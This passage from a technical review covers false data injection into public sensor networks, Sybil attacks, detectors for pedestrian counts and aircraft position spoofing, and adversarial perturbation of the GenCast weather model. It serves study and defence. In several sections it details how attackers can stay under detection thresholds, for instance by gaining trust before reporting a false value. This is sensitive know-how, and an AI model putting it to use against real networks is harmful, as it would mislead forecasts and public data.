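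The estimate moves by exactly $c$, but the residual doesn't change. A detector that uses only the residual will miss the attack at any threshold, unless it would have raised an alarm even without the attack.

For example, if two thermometers in the same garden read 11.8 and 12.2 °C, the estimate is their mean, 12, and the residuals are −0.2 and 0.2. An attacker who raises both readings by 5 °C moves the estimate to 17 but leaves the residuals unchanged. If the attacker raises only the first reading by 5 °C, the estimate becomes 14.5 and the residuals become 2.3 and −2.3.

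The result comes from *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009). Control centres use meter readings to estimate the condition of a grid, and engineers had assumed that bad readings would usually leave large residuals. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) tested the attack on simulated grids in a longer article with the same title. In the largest grid, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed only 10 to give one quantity of their choice a specific false value.

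Liu and colleagues point out that such an attack on a real grid would be difficult. The attacker would have to know the grid's current layout, which power companies keep in guarded control centres, and tamper with meters that are often in protected substations. Public sensor networks are much easier to attack because they publish their stations' positions and readings, and the code for some quality checks is also public.

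The attacker still has to change every sensor that would respond to the invented event. One unaltered thermometer in the garden would reveal that the extra five degrees are false. With $m$ sensors and $n$ unknown quantities, control of any $m - n + 1$ sensors is always enough to produce some undetectable error, though perhaps not the one the attacker wants. If six thermometers measure a single temperature, the attacker needs all six. But if a modeller uses the same six to estimate four separate local temperatures, any three are enough. Making a more detailed map from the same sensors therefore leaves fewer spare measurements for detecting false ones.

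Noise also helps the attacker here. Suppose the detector in the garden raises an alarm when the length of the residual vector exceeds 1. The attacker controls only the first thermometer and raises its reading by 1.8 degrees, to 13.6. The residuals are then 0.7 and −0.7, so the vector's length is 0.99, just below the limit. The estimate has risen by 0.9 degrees without triggering the alarm.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues describe a coordinated attack on pedestrian counters that has the same structure, with the invented flow of people in place of $c$.

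### Trust scores and truth discovery

A network could try to get around the majority limit by giving more weight to reliable contributors. The difficulty is that it usually doesn't know in advance who is reliable. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate the true values and the reliability of the sources together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give the general procedure:

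1. Give every source a starting weight, usually the same for all.
2. Estimate each true value as a weighted average or weighted vote.
3. Give each source a new weight according to how well it agrees with these estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results hardly change.

One widely used method, CRH, gives source $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{\sum_k d_k}{d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of the squared distances between the source's readings and the current estimates. Suppose three stations report 12, 13 and 20 °C. With equal weights, the first estimate is their average, 15. The squared distances are 9, 4 and 25, which add up to 38.

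| Reading | Squared distance from 15 | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 1.44 |
| 13 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.42 |

The weighted average is now 13.4. Another round brings it to 12.7, and the station at 20 has less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

When each source gives more than one reading, a source with a good record can outweigh the majority on a single question. In an example by Li and colleagues, two of three sources give Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya, but the method selects Hawaii because it rates the third source as more reliable overall. However, the method starts by weighting all sources equally, so the majority strongly influences which sources it rates as reliable.

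#### How three sensors can outweigh seven

*Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack that succeeds with far fewer than half the sensors. The attack targets a method that weights each sensor by 1 divided by its mean squared distance from the estimate. In the paper's example, seven honest sensors report between 19.4 and 20.4 °C. Two false sensors report about 13 °C, which pulls the average of all ten down to 18.45 °C, and a third false sensor reports exactly that average.

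The method starts with the plain average, so the third false sensor seems almost perfectly accurate. Its weight after the first round is over 600 million, while no honest sensor gets much more than 1. The estimate then stays at 18.45, nearly 1.5 degrees below the average of the honest sensors. The median, a much simpler method, would have done better, giving 19.67 for the same ten readings.

The third sensor doesn't have to match the average exactly. If its reading were a tenth of a degree from the average, its weight would be 100, still far more than the combined weight of all the honest sensors. On a public network, an attacker can estimate the average from the published readings.

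The weighting rule can also behave oddly without an attack. When Rezvani and colleagues ran it on eight ordinary sensors in a laboratory, it settled within six rounds on the readings of just one. Two crude false sensors reporting about 13 did little harm without the third to exploit the skewed average, so the weakness shows up only in a test with colluding sensors.

To fix this, they set the starting weights by comparing the sensors in pairs to estimate how biased and how erratic each one is, instead of starting from the plain average. In their experiments an attacker could still shift the final estimate considerably, so they added a test of each sensor's errors over time. Genuine measurement errors should roughly follow a bell curve, whereas the errors of a sensor that keeps reporting the skewed average are too regular. They discard sensors that fail this test and repeat the process for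 each new batch of readings, so passing once doesn't exempt a sensor later.

The method was tested on simulated data. On a volunteer network, a thermometer in the sun every afternoon would also have errors that do not follow a bell curve, so the test might remove many honest stations. An attacker who knew about the test could add random noise to the false readings to get past it, though the method would then give those readings somewhat less weight.

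#### False values within the normal range

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows that colluders need not report extreme values. The attacker keeps every false value between the lowest and highest honest values for the same item, which defeats a simple outlier test. Within those limits, a program repeatedly adjusts the false values and recalculates the weights to find the combination that shifts the result most.

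The attacks were tested on texts that people had rated for emotion from −100 to 100. When 10 per cent of the contributors were malicious, the average squared shift in CRH's results was 93.69, equivalent to about 10 points on the scale. The attacks also substantially increased errors in a set of temperature forecasts for 88 American cities.

The strongest attacker knows the method and every honest contributor's values. Fang and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of weather stations that publish their readings. A weaker attacker knows only some of the values and estimates the rest by resampling.

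Two proposed defences each substantially reduced the damage. One divides the contributors into groups, calculates a weighted average for each group and takes the median of these averages. It works only if false contributors control fewer than half of the groups. The other removes contributors with an unusually large influence on the result.

#### Good behaviour before a lie

Most truth discovery methods assume that a source is equally reliable all the time. A patient attacker can exploit this. Suppose a network weights each station by 1 divided by its mean squared error over its last 100 readings. Ten honest stations with a typical error of 1 degree each have a weight of 1. The attacker's station copies the published average of its neighbours, stays within about 0.2 degrees of the estimate and earns a weight of 25. Then it sends a reading that is 10 degrees too high. The estimate rises by

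$$\frac{25}{25 + 10} \times 10 \approx 7.1 \text{ degrees}.$$

If all eleven stations had equal weights, it would have risen by only 0.9 degrees, so the trust score made the attack about eight times as effective.

The effect of a second false reading depends on how the network measures errors. If it has the true temperature from a trusted instrument, the false station's weight falls to just below 1, and a second false reading of the same size moves the estimate by about 0.9 degrees. If the network instead compares stations with its own estimate, the false station appears to be only 2.9 degrees off and keeps a weight of about 8. The honest stations appear to be about 7 degrees off, so their weights drop to about 0.7, and a second false reading still moves the estimate by 5.5 degrees.

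Copying is difficult to detect in this case. Programs that look for copied data usually search for shared mistakes, because independent sources seldom make the same ones. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't work when somebody copies from a good source, as the attacker's station does until it starts reporting false data.

Dua and colleagues conclude that reputation systems are better at finding faulty sensors than malicious ones, because a malicious contributor will avoid sending outliers. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a more recent truth discovery scheme for data that people collect with their phones, still includes collusion among its threats, where workers submit similar data to mislead the calculation and claim rewards.

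### Why counting contributors fails

All the limits so far depend on the number of false sensors, a number that means little if one person can create as many as they like. Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that computers that know each other only through messages can't tell how many separate participants there are, at least not in a large system without a trusted authority to check identities.

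One idea is to give every newcomer a task, such as a computational puzzle, that uses up a scarce resource. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can complete it for about $\rho$ identities. The boards in home-built sensors are very slow. If a laptop is 10,000 times as fast, one person with a laptop can pass for about 10,000 sensors.

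The tests must also happen at the same time for every identity. Otherwise, the attacker can use one computer to pass them for any number of identities, one after another. Volunteers join a sensor network over many years, so having them all solve a puzzle at once would be impractical. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the operator can keep checking that each participant still holds the data it was given, but this data would use most of a small device's memory.

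Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs $q$ vouchers, an attacker who has obtained $q$ identities can use them to approve any number of others. Douceur also shows that if members check newcomers at different times, an attacker with the resources for just one identity can present a different one to each group of $q$ members, and each group will vouch for the one it checked.

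Public sensor networks have a central operator who could check identities, but an operator who lets anyone register, as in the New York radiation case, gives up most of this advantage. Newsome, Shi and colleagues found in *The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (2004) that an attacker using multiple identities could seriously damage a sensor network's functions, including its ability to detect misbehaviour.

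Some quality checks may favour an attacker who invents enough stations. A single invented station in an empty valley would fail CrowdQC+'s test for isolated stations, but if the attacker invented six, each would have the required five neighbours. If an honest volunteer later set up a thermometer in the same valley, its readings would look like the outliers.

### What can make a false majority harder to build

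If every identity requires a physical device, the cost of an attack depends on how many honest stations the attacker must outnumber. Dua and colleagues expected their trusted sensor to cost at most $50 in mass production. At that price, outnumbering the 1,513 volunteer stations in the German temperature study would cost about $75,000. Outnumbering five stations around one street would cost only $300, which is little obstacle if a large bet depends on the result. Buying a few genuine devices would also be far cheaper than breaking into their security chips, since the most recent such attack that Dua and colleagues mention took about six months and equipment worth around $200,000.

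Setting up many physical stations is harder than creating many accounts. Douceur left direct cables between computers out of the analysis because a cable already identifies the machine at the other end. A sensor network could get similar assurance by having someone visit the stations, but random visits are unlikely to find a small group of invented ones. If six out of 1,500 stations don't exist, ten random visits have about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would make more sense to visit new clusters of stations and stations that strongly influence an important forecast.

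A few trusted anchor sensors can do more than a large number of unknown ones. In the example with two thermometers, one protected instrument in the same garden would reveal that somebody had raised both readings by 5 degrees. More generally, let $H_P$ contain the rows of $H$ that belong to protected sensors. An attacker cannot change these sensors' readings, so a stealthy injection must satisfy

$$H_P\,c = 0.$$

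If the protected sensors can determine all the unknown quantities, the only solution is $c = 0$, and no perfectly stealthy injection is possible. This takes at least as many protected sensors as unknown quantities. One protected thermometer could check a town's average temperature, but not the temperature of each street. Small false changes could still go undetected in the measurement noise.

Anchors help trust scores too. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known true values can improve truth discovery, because the method no longer has to use agreement with the majority to estimate which sources are reliable. But anchors are attractive targets for manipulation. The suspected manipulation in Paris involved an official airport thermometer, the kind of instrument a network's operators would choose as an anchor.

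A different kind of measurement can expose sensors that agree on a false reading. Rainfall records explained the brief rises in radiation over Cyprus, and satellite images may show whether there was smoke over a district where every dust sensor reports it. In the equations, each such measurement adds a row to $H$ that the attacker must also satisfy.

How much the extra row helps depends on its precision. If a weather forecast has a typical error of 2 degrees, a false rise of 5 degrees is 2.5 times that error and should stand out, but a rise of 2 degrees probably won't. The forecast must also be independent of the stations it is used to check. A model such as ObsCast, which takes public station readings as input, might reproduce the false rise and appear to confirm it.

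### Assumptions that real networks break

Many of these methods assume that honest sensors make independent errors. Rosas, Chen and Gündüz (2018) make this assumption in *Social learning for resilient data fusion against data falsification attacks* because the general problem with correlated signals is too hard to compute. They note that the assumption holds when each sensor's noise has a local cause, such as heat in its own circuits, but not when the sensors share a source of noise.

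Volunteer sensors share several. They often contain the same parts, respond in the same way to humidity and stand on similar balconies. If the errors of $n$ equally good sensors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent sensors. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sensors are worth about two. The PurpleAir sensors that missed the dust storm near St Louis shared an error in this way.

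Rosas and colleagues also assume that the attacker captures sensors at random, because in their scheme the operator keeps changing the order in which sensors pass on their decisions. This makes no sensor a better target than another. On a weather map, however, an attacker can see which stations are closest to the place that matters.

Another common assumption is that the operator knows the physics. Fawzi and colleagues assume exact values for $A$ and $C$, but nobody has an exact equation for the temperature in every courtyard or the movement of smoke between two houses. If the model is wrong, untampered readings leave large residuals, and the operator has to raise the alarm threshold. Suppose the two thermometers in the garden can differ by 4 degrees without tampering because one is in the shade. An attacker who controls one of them can then raise the estimate by about 2 degrees without causing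 an alarm.

Attackers face some of the same uncertainty. An injection that is invisible in a simplified model may leave a residual in a more accurate one, and Liu and colleagues warn that attacks based on their linear model may have limited effect on large grids. This uncertainty protects less when the detector uses a simplified model with published code, because the attacker then needs to fit only that model.

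Finally, enough sensors must overlap. Dense city networks may have enough for temperature over a few kilometres, but probably not for smoke from a single chimney. Most streets in Melbourne have no pedestrian counter, let alone the three needed to correct a single false one. A detector there has to compare counts from different streets, using the fact that people who walk into an area must either stay there or walk out.

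## Experiments that inject false data and test detectors

Known fraudulent readings are scarce, so researchers make their own. They take a real record, change some of the values and run a detector on the result. Because they know which values they changed, they can measure the share of attacks caught, how long detection takes and how often the detector flags unaltered data. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the other two measures, since a detector that flagged every reading would catch every attack immediately.

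Researchers who inject false data have to assume that nobody had already falsified the original record. They also test only the attacks they thought of.

### The Melbourne pedestrian counters

In a September 2026 study, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether the movement of people through streets could expose false counts. They used hourly data from 2019 to 2024. Of the 79 counters in the archive, 58 had stayed in one place, had enough data and could be matched to a street. The map had 4,013 junctions and 9,842 walkable segments, with each walking direction counted as a separate segment. The 58 counters covered 116 of these segments, or 1.18 per cent.

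They trained the detector on data up to June 2022, leaving out the pandemic months, and used the second half of 2022 to set the alarm threshold. They then injected attacks into the data for 2023 and 2024. The replay attacks reused data from a day or a week earlier, the bias in the ramp attacks took one, seven or 30 days to reach full size, and the scaling factors ranged from 0.6 to 1.6. The coordinated attacks again used an invented flow of people. The attacker controlled from one counter up to 20, about a third of the total.

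#### Conservation of flow

The detector relies on a "digital twin", a model that estimates the number of people walking along every segment and corrects its estimates as new counts arrive. Each hour it calculates a score with two parts:

$$z = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2$$

The first part compares the reported counts $y$ with the forecast $\hat{y}$, scaled by $\Sigma$ to account for the usual forecast error. The second part assumes that people do not appear or vanish at a junction. For each junction, $r$ contains the estimated flow in minus the flow out, adjusted for people who enter or leave buildings, stations and car parks. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this second part counts.

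Suppose 300 people an hour walk into a junction with two exits and no shops, and 180 of them leave by the first exit. The other 120 must leave by the second, even if it has no counter. If an attacker raises the count at the first exit to 280, the model can balance the junction only by moving 100 people from the second exit to the first. That changes the flow into the next junctions, which must balance too. An attacker who controls one counter can't change the counts everywhere else to match. The model's allowance for people entering and leaving buildings needs a limit, because otherwise it could account for any discrepancy by adding people who came out of a shop.

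#### The alarm threshold

Many detectors have thresholds that somebody chose by hand. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues used conformal calibration, which sets the threshold by ranking scores from a period assumed to be clean. For $n$ clean hours and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

With 999 clean hours and a target of 1 per cent, $k$ is 990. If a new honest hour comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent. The scores do not have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

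The hours must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their statistics. Pedestrian counts aren't, because activity changes with the seasons. A threshold calculated once from the half-year of clean data flagged 2.4 per cent of hours with genuine data instead of 1 per cent. The researchers used an adaptive version, which adjusts the threshold according to how many alarms it has recently raised. This brought the rate down to 1.1 per cent, or about 96 hours a year, but the guarantee no longer applied to any individual hour.

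The pandemic months were a harder test for the adaptive detector. Pedestrian counts fell to about a tenth of their usual level, and the detector flagged 42 per cent of the hours in the first month, although nobody had injected an attack. It took 19 days to recover. A fixed threshold of five standard deviations flagged 83 per cent of the hours that month and never recovered. The researchers do not call their result a success, because a sudden drop everywhere at first looks like a coordinated scaling attack.

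The adaptation could also help an attacker, because the rule responds to true alarms as well as false ones. If operators ignored a large, steady falsification for three weeks, the detector might start to treat it as normal, as it did with the empty streets.

#### Delays and missed attacks

In the main comparison, the attacker controlled five counters at points that many walking routes pass through. Every detector had the same false-alarm rate, 1.1 per cent of hours. CATCH, published in 2025, was the strongest of the rival detectors. The table gives the median time to the first alarm.

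| Attack | With conservation | Same model without it | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling by 0.8 | 13 hours | 15 hours | 14 hours |
| Replay | 15 hours | 18 hours | 17 hours |
| Thirty-day ramp | 79 hours | 88 hours | 86 hours |
| Coordinated | 31 hours | 95 hours | 93 hours |
| Optimized against the detector | 64 hours | None within a week | None within a week |

The flow conservation rule made little difference to the detection of simple attacks. The full detector failed to detect 2 per cent of the scaling attacks, 3 per cent of the replays and 26 per cent of the ramps within a week, compared with 3, 4 and 30 per cent for CATCH. For the coordinated attack, the rule cut the detection delay by two-thirds. Without it, the detector was no faster than CATCH, so the improvement came from the rule rather than a generally better model.

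Some of these delays are close to what luck would produce. The study counts the first alarm after an attack begins as a detection, whatever caused the alarm. A program that flagged 1.1 per cent of hours at random would raise its first alarm after a median of 63 hours, and would raise at least one within a week 84 per cent of the time:

$$1 - 0.989^{168} \approx 0.84$$

The 79 hours for the ramp is therefore poor evidence of detection, and Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues themselves call the thirty-day ramp effectively invisible within a week. The 64 hours for the optimized attack might be partly luck as well, although the other detectors usually raised no alarm all week, which suggests that conservation helped. The comparison is rough because real false alarms probably come in clusters, for example during a festival, which lengthens the typical wait for the first one. The delays for the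 scaling, replay and coordinated attacks are well below the delay expected from random false alarms.

#### The attack margin

Delays show how a detector performs against particular attacks. To estimate how much damage remains possible, the researchers defined the attack margin:

$$M = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{with}}}{I_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $I$ is the worst damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, with or without the conservation rule. Damage is how far the attack shifts the estimated flows, as a share of all pedestrian-hours in the city. A margin of 0 means the rule gave no protection, and a margin of 1 means it prevented all the damage.

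The simulated attacker knows the whole model and its threshold. A program repeatedly changes the false counts in the direction that does the most damage, and scales them back whenever the score would exceed the threshold. With one compromised counter, the attacker could misplace 9.4 per cent of pedestrian-hours without the rule and 4.3 per cent with it, a margin of 0.54. With 20 counters, the attacker could misplace 62.8 per cent without the rule and about 51 per cent with it, so the margin fell to 0.19. An attacker with a third of the counters can invent a flow that nearly balances at every junction.

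The rule depends on the real street map. When the researchers linked street segments by distance, the margin with five compromised counters fell from 0.39 to 0.09, although the detector still caught most of the simple attacks. A distance graph only requires nearby flows to be similar, which an attacker can easily arrange. It can also link streets on opposite sides of a railway, even though nobody can walk directly between them.

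The margin is only an estimate, because the program may not find the most damaging attack. The researchers expect that a stronger search would lower it. They studied only one city, at hourly resolution, and their model had to learn the allowances for buildings and stations because nobody had measured them. They say their weakest assumption is that the calibration period was clean.

Streets without counters also have no record of their true flow. As a partial check, the researchers withheld ten counters and estimated their counts from the other 48. The error was 23 per cent smaller than with kriging on the same street map, but this advantage disappeared more than four segments from a counter. On most streets, the margin therefore describes changes to a model's estimate that nobody can check against a real count.

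### Aircraft heard by several receivers

Aircraft positions are easier to check because one radio message may reach several volunteers' receivers. The signal travels about 300 metres per microsecond. If an aircraft is 30 kilometres from one receiver and 90 from another, its message should reach the second 200 microseconds later. A transmitter somewhere else will usually produce a different delay, whatever position it broadcasts.

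Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic (2016), in *A Localization Approach for Crowdsourced Air Traffic Communication Networks*, checked data from five OpenSky receivers by estimating where each message was sent from. They divided the sky at cruising altitude into squares and calculated the delays that a message from each square should produce. For each real message, they found the five squares with the most similar delays, averaged the squares' positions, and compared this average with the position in the message.

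They ran the check on 1,341 genuine flights and on 1,000 simulated runs of each of two attackers. The first drove along the ground while broadcasting the track of a real flight, on average 78 kilometres away. The check caught it within 9 or 15 messages, depending on the threshold. The second was an aircraft that started on its declared course and then turned away by 10 to 45 degrees. Catching it took up to 40 messages, or about 40 seconds if half the messages were lost.

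None of the genuine flights set off an alarm, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds so that none would. By the reasoning behind conformal calibration, if the threshold is just above the highest of 1,341 scores from genuine flights, the next genuine flight has about a 1 in 1,342 chance of exceeding it. OpenSky was recording over 16,000 aircraft a day at the time, so that would mean roughly a dozen false alarms daily, even if the check worked as well everywhere those aircraft flew as it did in the test.

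Coverage is a bigger limitation. The average error in locating an aircraft was 312 metres with messages from three receivers, but 27 kilometres with messages from two. In a sample of 63 million messages from eight Swiss receivers, only 14 per cent had reached three or more.

#### Silence as evidence

The check can also work without precise clocks. Jansen, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Trust the Crowd*, used only the list of receivers that had reported each message. They trained a decision-tree model on 133 million messages that 729 receivers in Europe had recorded on one day, so that it learned which receivers usually report an aircraft from each square of about 10 kilometres. If seven receivers normally cover a square but only one reports a message from it, the message is suspicious. One missing report is weak evidence, because a receiver may miss 10 to 75 per cent of messages, so the program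 averages the results over several minutes.

They also simulated a Sybil attack, in which an attacker adds as many receivers as there are honest ones in the area and has them all report an aircraft that doesn't exist. The model's score still dropped immediately, because none of the honest receivers had reported the aircraft. The method needs at least three honest receivers, and about 63 per cent of the European area met that condition. It also assumes that the attacker can't send reports under the honest receivers' identities.

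Jansen and colleagues also tested false satellite positioning, moving an aircraft's reported track gradually away from the real one. With a deviation of 5 degrees and a ten-minute average, the program caught 96 per cent of the attacks within an hour, after a median of 15 minutes. With a deviation of 1 degree, it caught 76 per cent after a median of 38 minutes. The false-alarm rate was again zero by design, because they set the threshold at the lowest score among the 1,000 test tracks. They also trained the model on attacks simulated the same way as the test attacks, so the results may not carry over to an unfamiliar method of attack.

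An attacker can do better by using several transmitters. *Trust the Crowd* relies on attackers not knowing where the receivers are, because an attacker who knew could place a weak transmitter near each one and choose which of them received a message. *Investigation of Multi-device Location Spoofing Attacks on Air Traffic Control* describes such an attack on OpenSky's timing check, carried out with ordinary software-defined radios. The timing errors of the false signals were indistinguishable from those of real aircraft. Small differences in the radios' frequency and phase might still reveal the false signals, but a detector would need more data than the arrival times to find them.

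#### Eight months of real traffic

Baege, Schaller and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, applied a timing check to eight months of OpenSky data from Central Europe without assuming that the receivers were trustworthy. For each pair of receivers, the program measured how much the difference between expected and actual delays varied along a flight. It first discarded receivers with high median variation, then judged each flight by the median of the remaining pairs. A few bad receivers therefore had little effect, but the method fails if most pairs include a bad receiver.

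The search found no clear evidence of widespread spoofing. It found many faults, including imprecise clocks, receivers with the wrong declared location, an aircraft that sent bad positions for long periods, and two aircraft using the same identifier. The thresholds were loose enough to miss subtle attacks, so the result does not rule them out.

Baege and colleagues altered message arrival times in about 1 per cent of the flights from part of February 2023, so that the messages appeared to come from a stationary transmitter. The program caught 81 per cent of these attacks, or 97 per cent for flights with more than 1,000 messages, and flagged 0.08 per cent of unaltered flights. In a second test, they simulated aircraft that false satellite signals had turned 20 degrees off course. The program caught only 48 per cent of these, partly because a receiver with the wrong declared location produces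 a similar pattern.

Recent work has moved towards looking for real interference. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) examines about 607 million OpenSky reports from Northeast Asia. It adds a check for receiver clock errors, which can make an aircraft seem to jump even though its broadcast positions are consistent. Its detections matched the dates of an official warning about satellite navigation better than an earlier method's did. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) applies similar rules to ships' position reports and finds repeated signs of spoofing in places including the Baltic. The rules also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be ordinary data errors. Researchers who study real events don't have to invent an attack, but they seldom have a complete list of those events, so they can't calculate how many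 they missed.

### False locations from phones

People who carry sensors can lie about where they took a reading. *Detecting Location Fraud in Indoor Mobile Crowdsensing* (Xu, Zheng and Tahoun, 2017) has the unusual advantage that it includes data from participants who really cheated. They were playing MobiBee, a treasure hunt in which players scanned printed codes around a building and their phones recorded Wi-Fi signal strengths and the magnetic field. Two of the five most active players had copied codes and scanned them elsewhere. The researchers identified them from the Wi-Fi network names in their data and confirmed the cheating in interviews.

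The detection program estimated which combination of signals belonged to each place and how reliable each player was. It flagged 82 per cent of the falsified records, and 87 per cent of the records it flagged were false. The test was small. The initial search could find only cheats whose data contained the wrong network names, so a more careful cheat might have been put in the "honest" group.

In a second test, volunteers imitated 20 users, five of whom forged codes, and the researchers moved some codes to the wrong places. Simple checks for unfamiliar networks and impossible walking speeds flagged no honest records but caught only 9 per cent of the false ones. Adding the program raised this to 78 per cent, but 38 per cent of the flagged records were honest. Xu and colleagues prefer the combined version because false records contaminate the dataset. This is reasonable if plenty of honest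 data remains, but less so if the flagged record is the only one from a room.

The program assumed that each cheat collected all the false records in one place, which would not hold for someone who cheated from several places or a group who shared forged data. In *On sensor data verification for participatory sensing systems*, Mendez and Labrador (2013) ran a test on air-quality readings in which they varied both the number of malicious users and how closely those users conspired. Their combination of methods performed as well as the best single method and ran considerably faster.

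Another approach is to track each contributor's reliability from one round to the next. *RDPP-TD* adds past reputation to the weights in truth discovery and reports data quality up to 33.3 per cent better than earlier schemes. This should help most against people who cheat often, and least against a group that earns a good reputation before it starts cheating.

### How scores can mislead

The Melbourne study reports scores under "point adjustment", a generous rule that credits a detector with catching every hour of an attack if it flags any hour of it. If a detector flags one hour of a week-long attack, the rule raises its detection rate from 0.6 per cent to 100 per cent. The random program described above would get full credit for 84 per cent of such attacks. On the optimized attack, all the detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 under this rule, but between 0.11 and 0.57 on a stricter score.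 Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues included the point-adjusted scores only to show how uninformative they are.

Overall accuracy can be just as uninformative. In the second phone test, 82 per cent of the records were genuine, so a program that never flagged anything would have been 82 per cent accurate. The real program was 87 per cent accurate, only five percentage points better.

Thresholds can also make a comparison unfair. In the Melbourne study, a fixed threshold of three standard deviations flagged 4.7 per cent of honest hours, and one of five standard deviations flagged 0.6 per cent. A detector with the lower threshold would probably catch attacks sooner even if its scores were no better. If researchers tune their own method and leave the others at their usual settings, any difference in results may come from the tuning. Comparing all the detectors at the same measured false-alarm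 rate, as the Melbourne study did, avoids most of this problem. Researchers should also set the threshold on different data from the test data, which neither Strohmeier and colleagues nor Jansen and colleagues did.

A detector may learn to recognize the conditions in which the test data were recorded instead of the attack. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (Ying, Mazer and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained to recognize false aircraft messages from their radio signals at a single receiver. It caught 99.34 per cent of the false messages, with a false-alarm rate of 0.43 per cent. But the researchers had recorded the genuine messages outdoors and the false ones in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes, so the network could have learned to distinguish the two settings. A fairer test would need genuine and false signals recorded in the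 same surroundings, though broadcasting false aircraft messages outdoors would be dangerous and illegal.

Test results also depend on which attacks are included. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for water-quality monitoring, dropped an attack that replaced a sensor's readings with zeros, because zeros are trivial to detect and a real interruption causes missing or old data instead. Of the 14 attacks in the released stream, only one is an ordinary false data injection and only one is a stealthy injection. A detector can therefore catch only 0 or 100 per cent of the stealthy attacks, and neither result would be much evidence of whether it would catch another.

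Most simulated attackers also follow a fixed recipe while the researchers adjust the detector. Once the detector's code is public, an operator should expect attackers to adapt to the detector instead. In the Melbourne results, CATCH usually detected a replay within a day, but in the median run it raised no alarm for a week against an attacker who had optimized the false counts. A high score against fixed attacks is therefore useful for judging the risk from careless attackers, but much less so for those who adapt. An experiment that gives the attacker the code, the threshold and time to practise is a better guide to the worst case, though it may exaggerate the danger from someone uploading meaningless data for fun.

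### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if falsification is rare. Suppose 10 sensors in a network of 10,000 send falsified data. A detector that catches 95 per cent of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag, on average, about 10 of those sensors and about 100 of the others.

| | Sensors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 10 | 9.5 |
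| Honest | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| All | 10,000 | 109.4 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 flagged sensors are falsified, or about 9 in 100. In general, if a share $\pi$ of sensors is falsified, the detector catches a share $d$ of them and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

This problem is easy to miss in experiments because they usually contain far more attacks than a working network would. In the OpenSky test with the stationary transmitter, about 1 per cent of the flights were false, and roughly 90 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. If only 1 flight in 10,000 had been false, about 9 per cent of the flags would have been correct, even with the detector's false-alarm rate of 0.08 per cent. Baege and colleagues calculated that a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have produced over 58,000 false alarms in their eight months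 of data.

In the example with 10,000 sensors, improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 10 falsified sensors, still only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise that share to nearly half.

A second test can also help. If it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, about nine falsified sensors and one honest sensor would fail both tests, so 90 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Independence is difficult to achieve with similar tests, since two neighbour checks on the same smoke plume would probably flag the same honest sensor. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the device's upload record or a site visit.

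## Experiments on what false readings do to models

No filter catches every false reading, and the harm from those that get through depends on the model that receives them. Researchers have altered the inputs to trained weather models and corrupted the archived data used to train traffic, energy and weather models. Small, carefully chosen changes did a great deal of damage in both kinds of experiment, but most of the experiments gave the attacker far more access than the owner of a garden weather station would have.

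### False extremes in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck tested whether small changes to the input maps of GenCast, a Google weather model trained on records of past weather, could make it forecast an extreme event that was not coming. GenCast takes two maps of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and generates the next one by starting from random noise and refining it until it looks like plausible weather. It repeats this process to forecast further ahead.

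They chose 100 populated places, used data from 2022 and altered it two days ahead. Adding about 0.08 per cent noise was enough to produce false extremes of wind and temperature, and less than 0.05 per cent was enough for rain. Noise of 0.25 per cent changed the forecast by 30.7 metres per second for wind, 24.6 °C for temperature or 221 millimetres for rain. That change in wind speed would turn a light breeze into roughly hurricane-force wind.

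Random errors of the same size would probably have had little effect, because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a forecast depends on 10,000 values, and a small error in any one of them moves it by 0.001 degrees up or down. Errors with random signs would typically move the forecast by $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$ degrees, but an attacker who chooses every sign could move it by 10 degrees.

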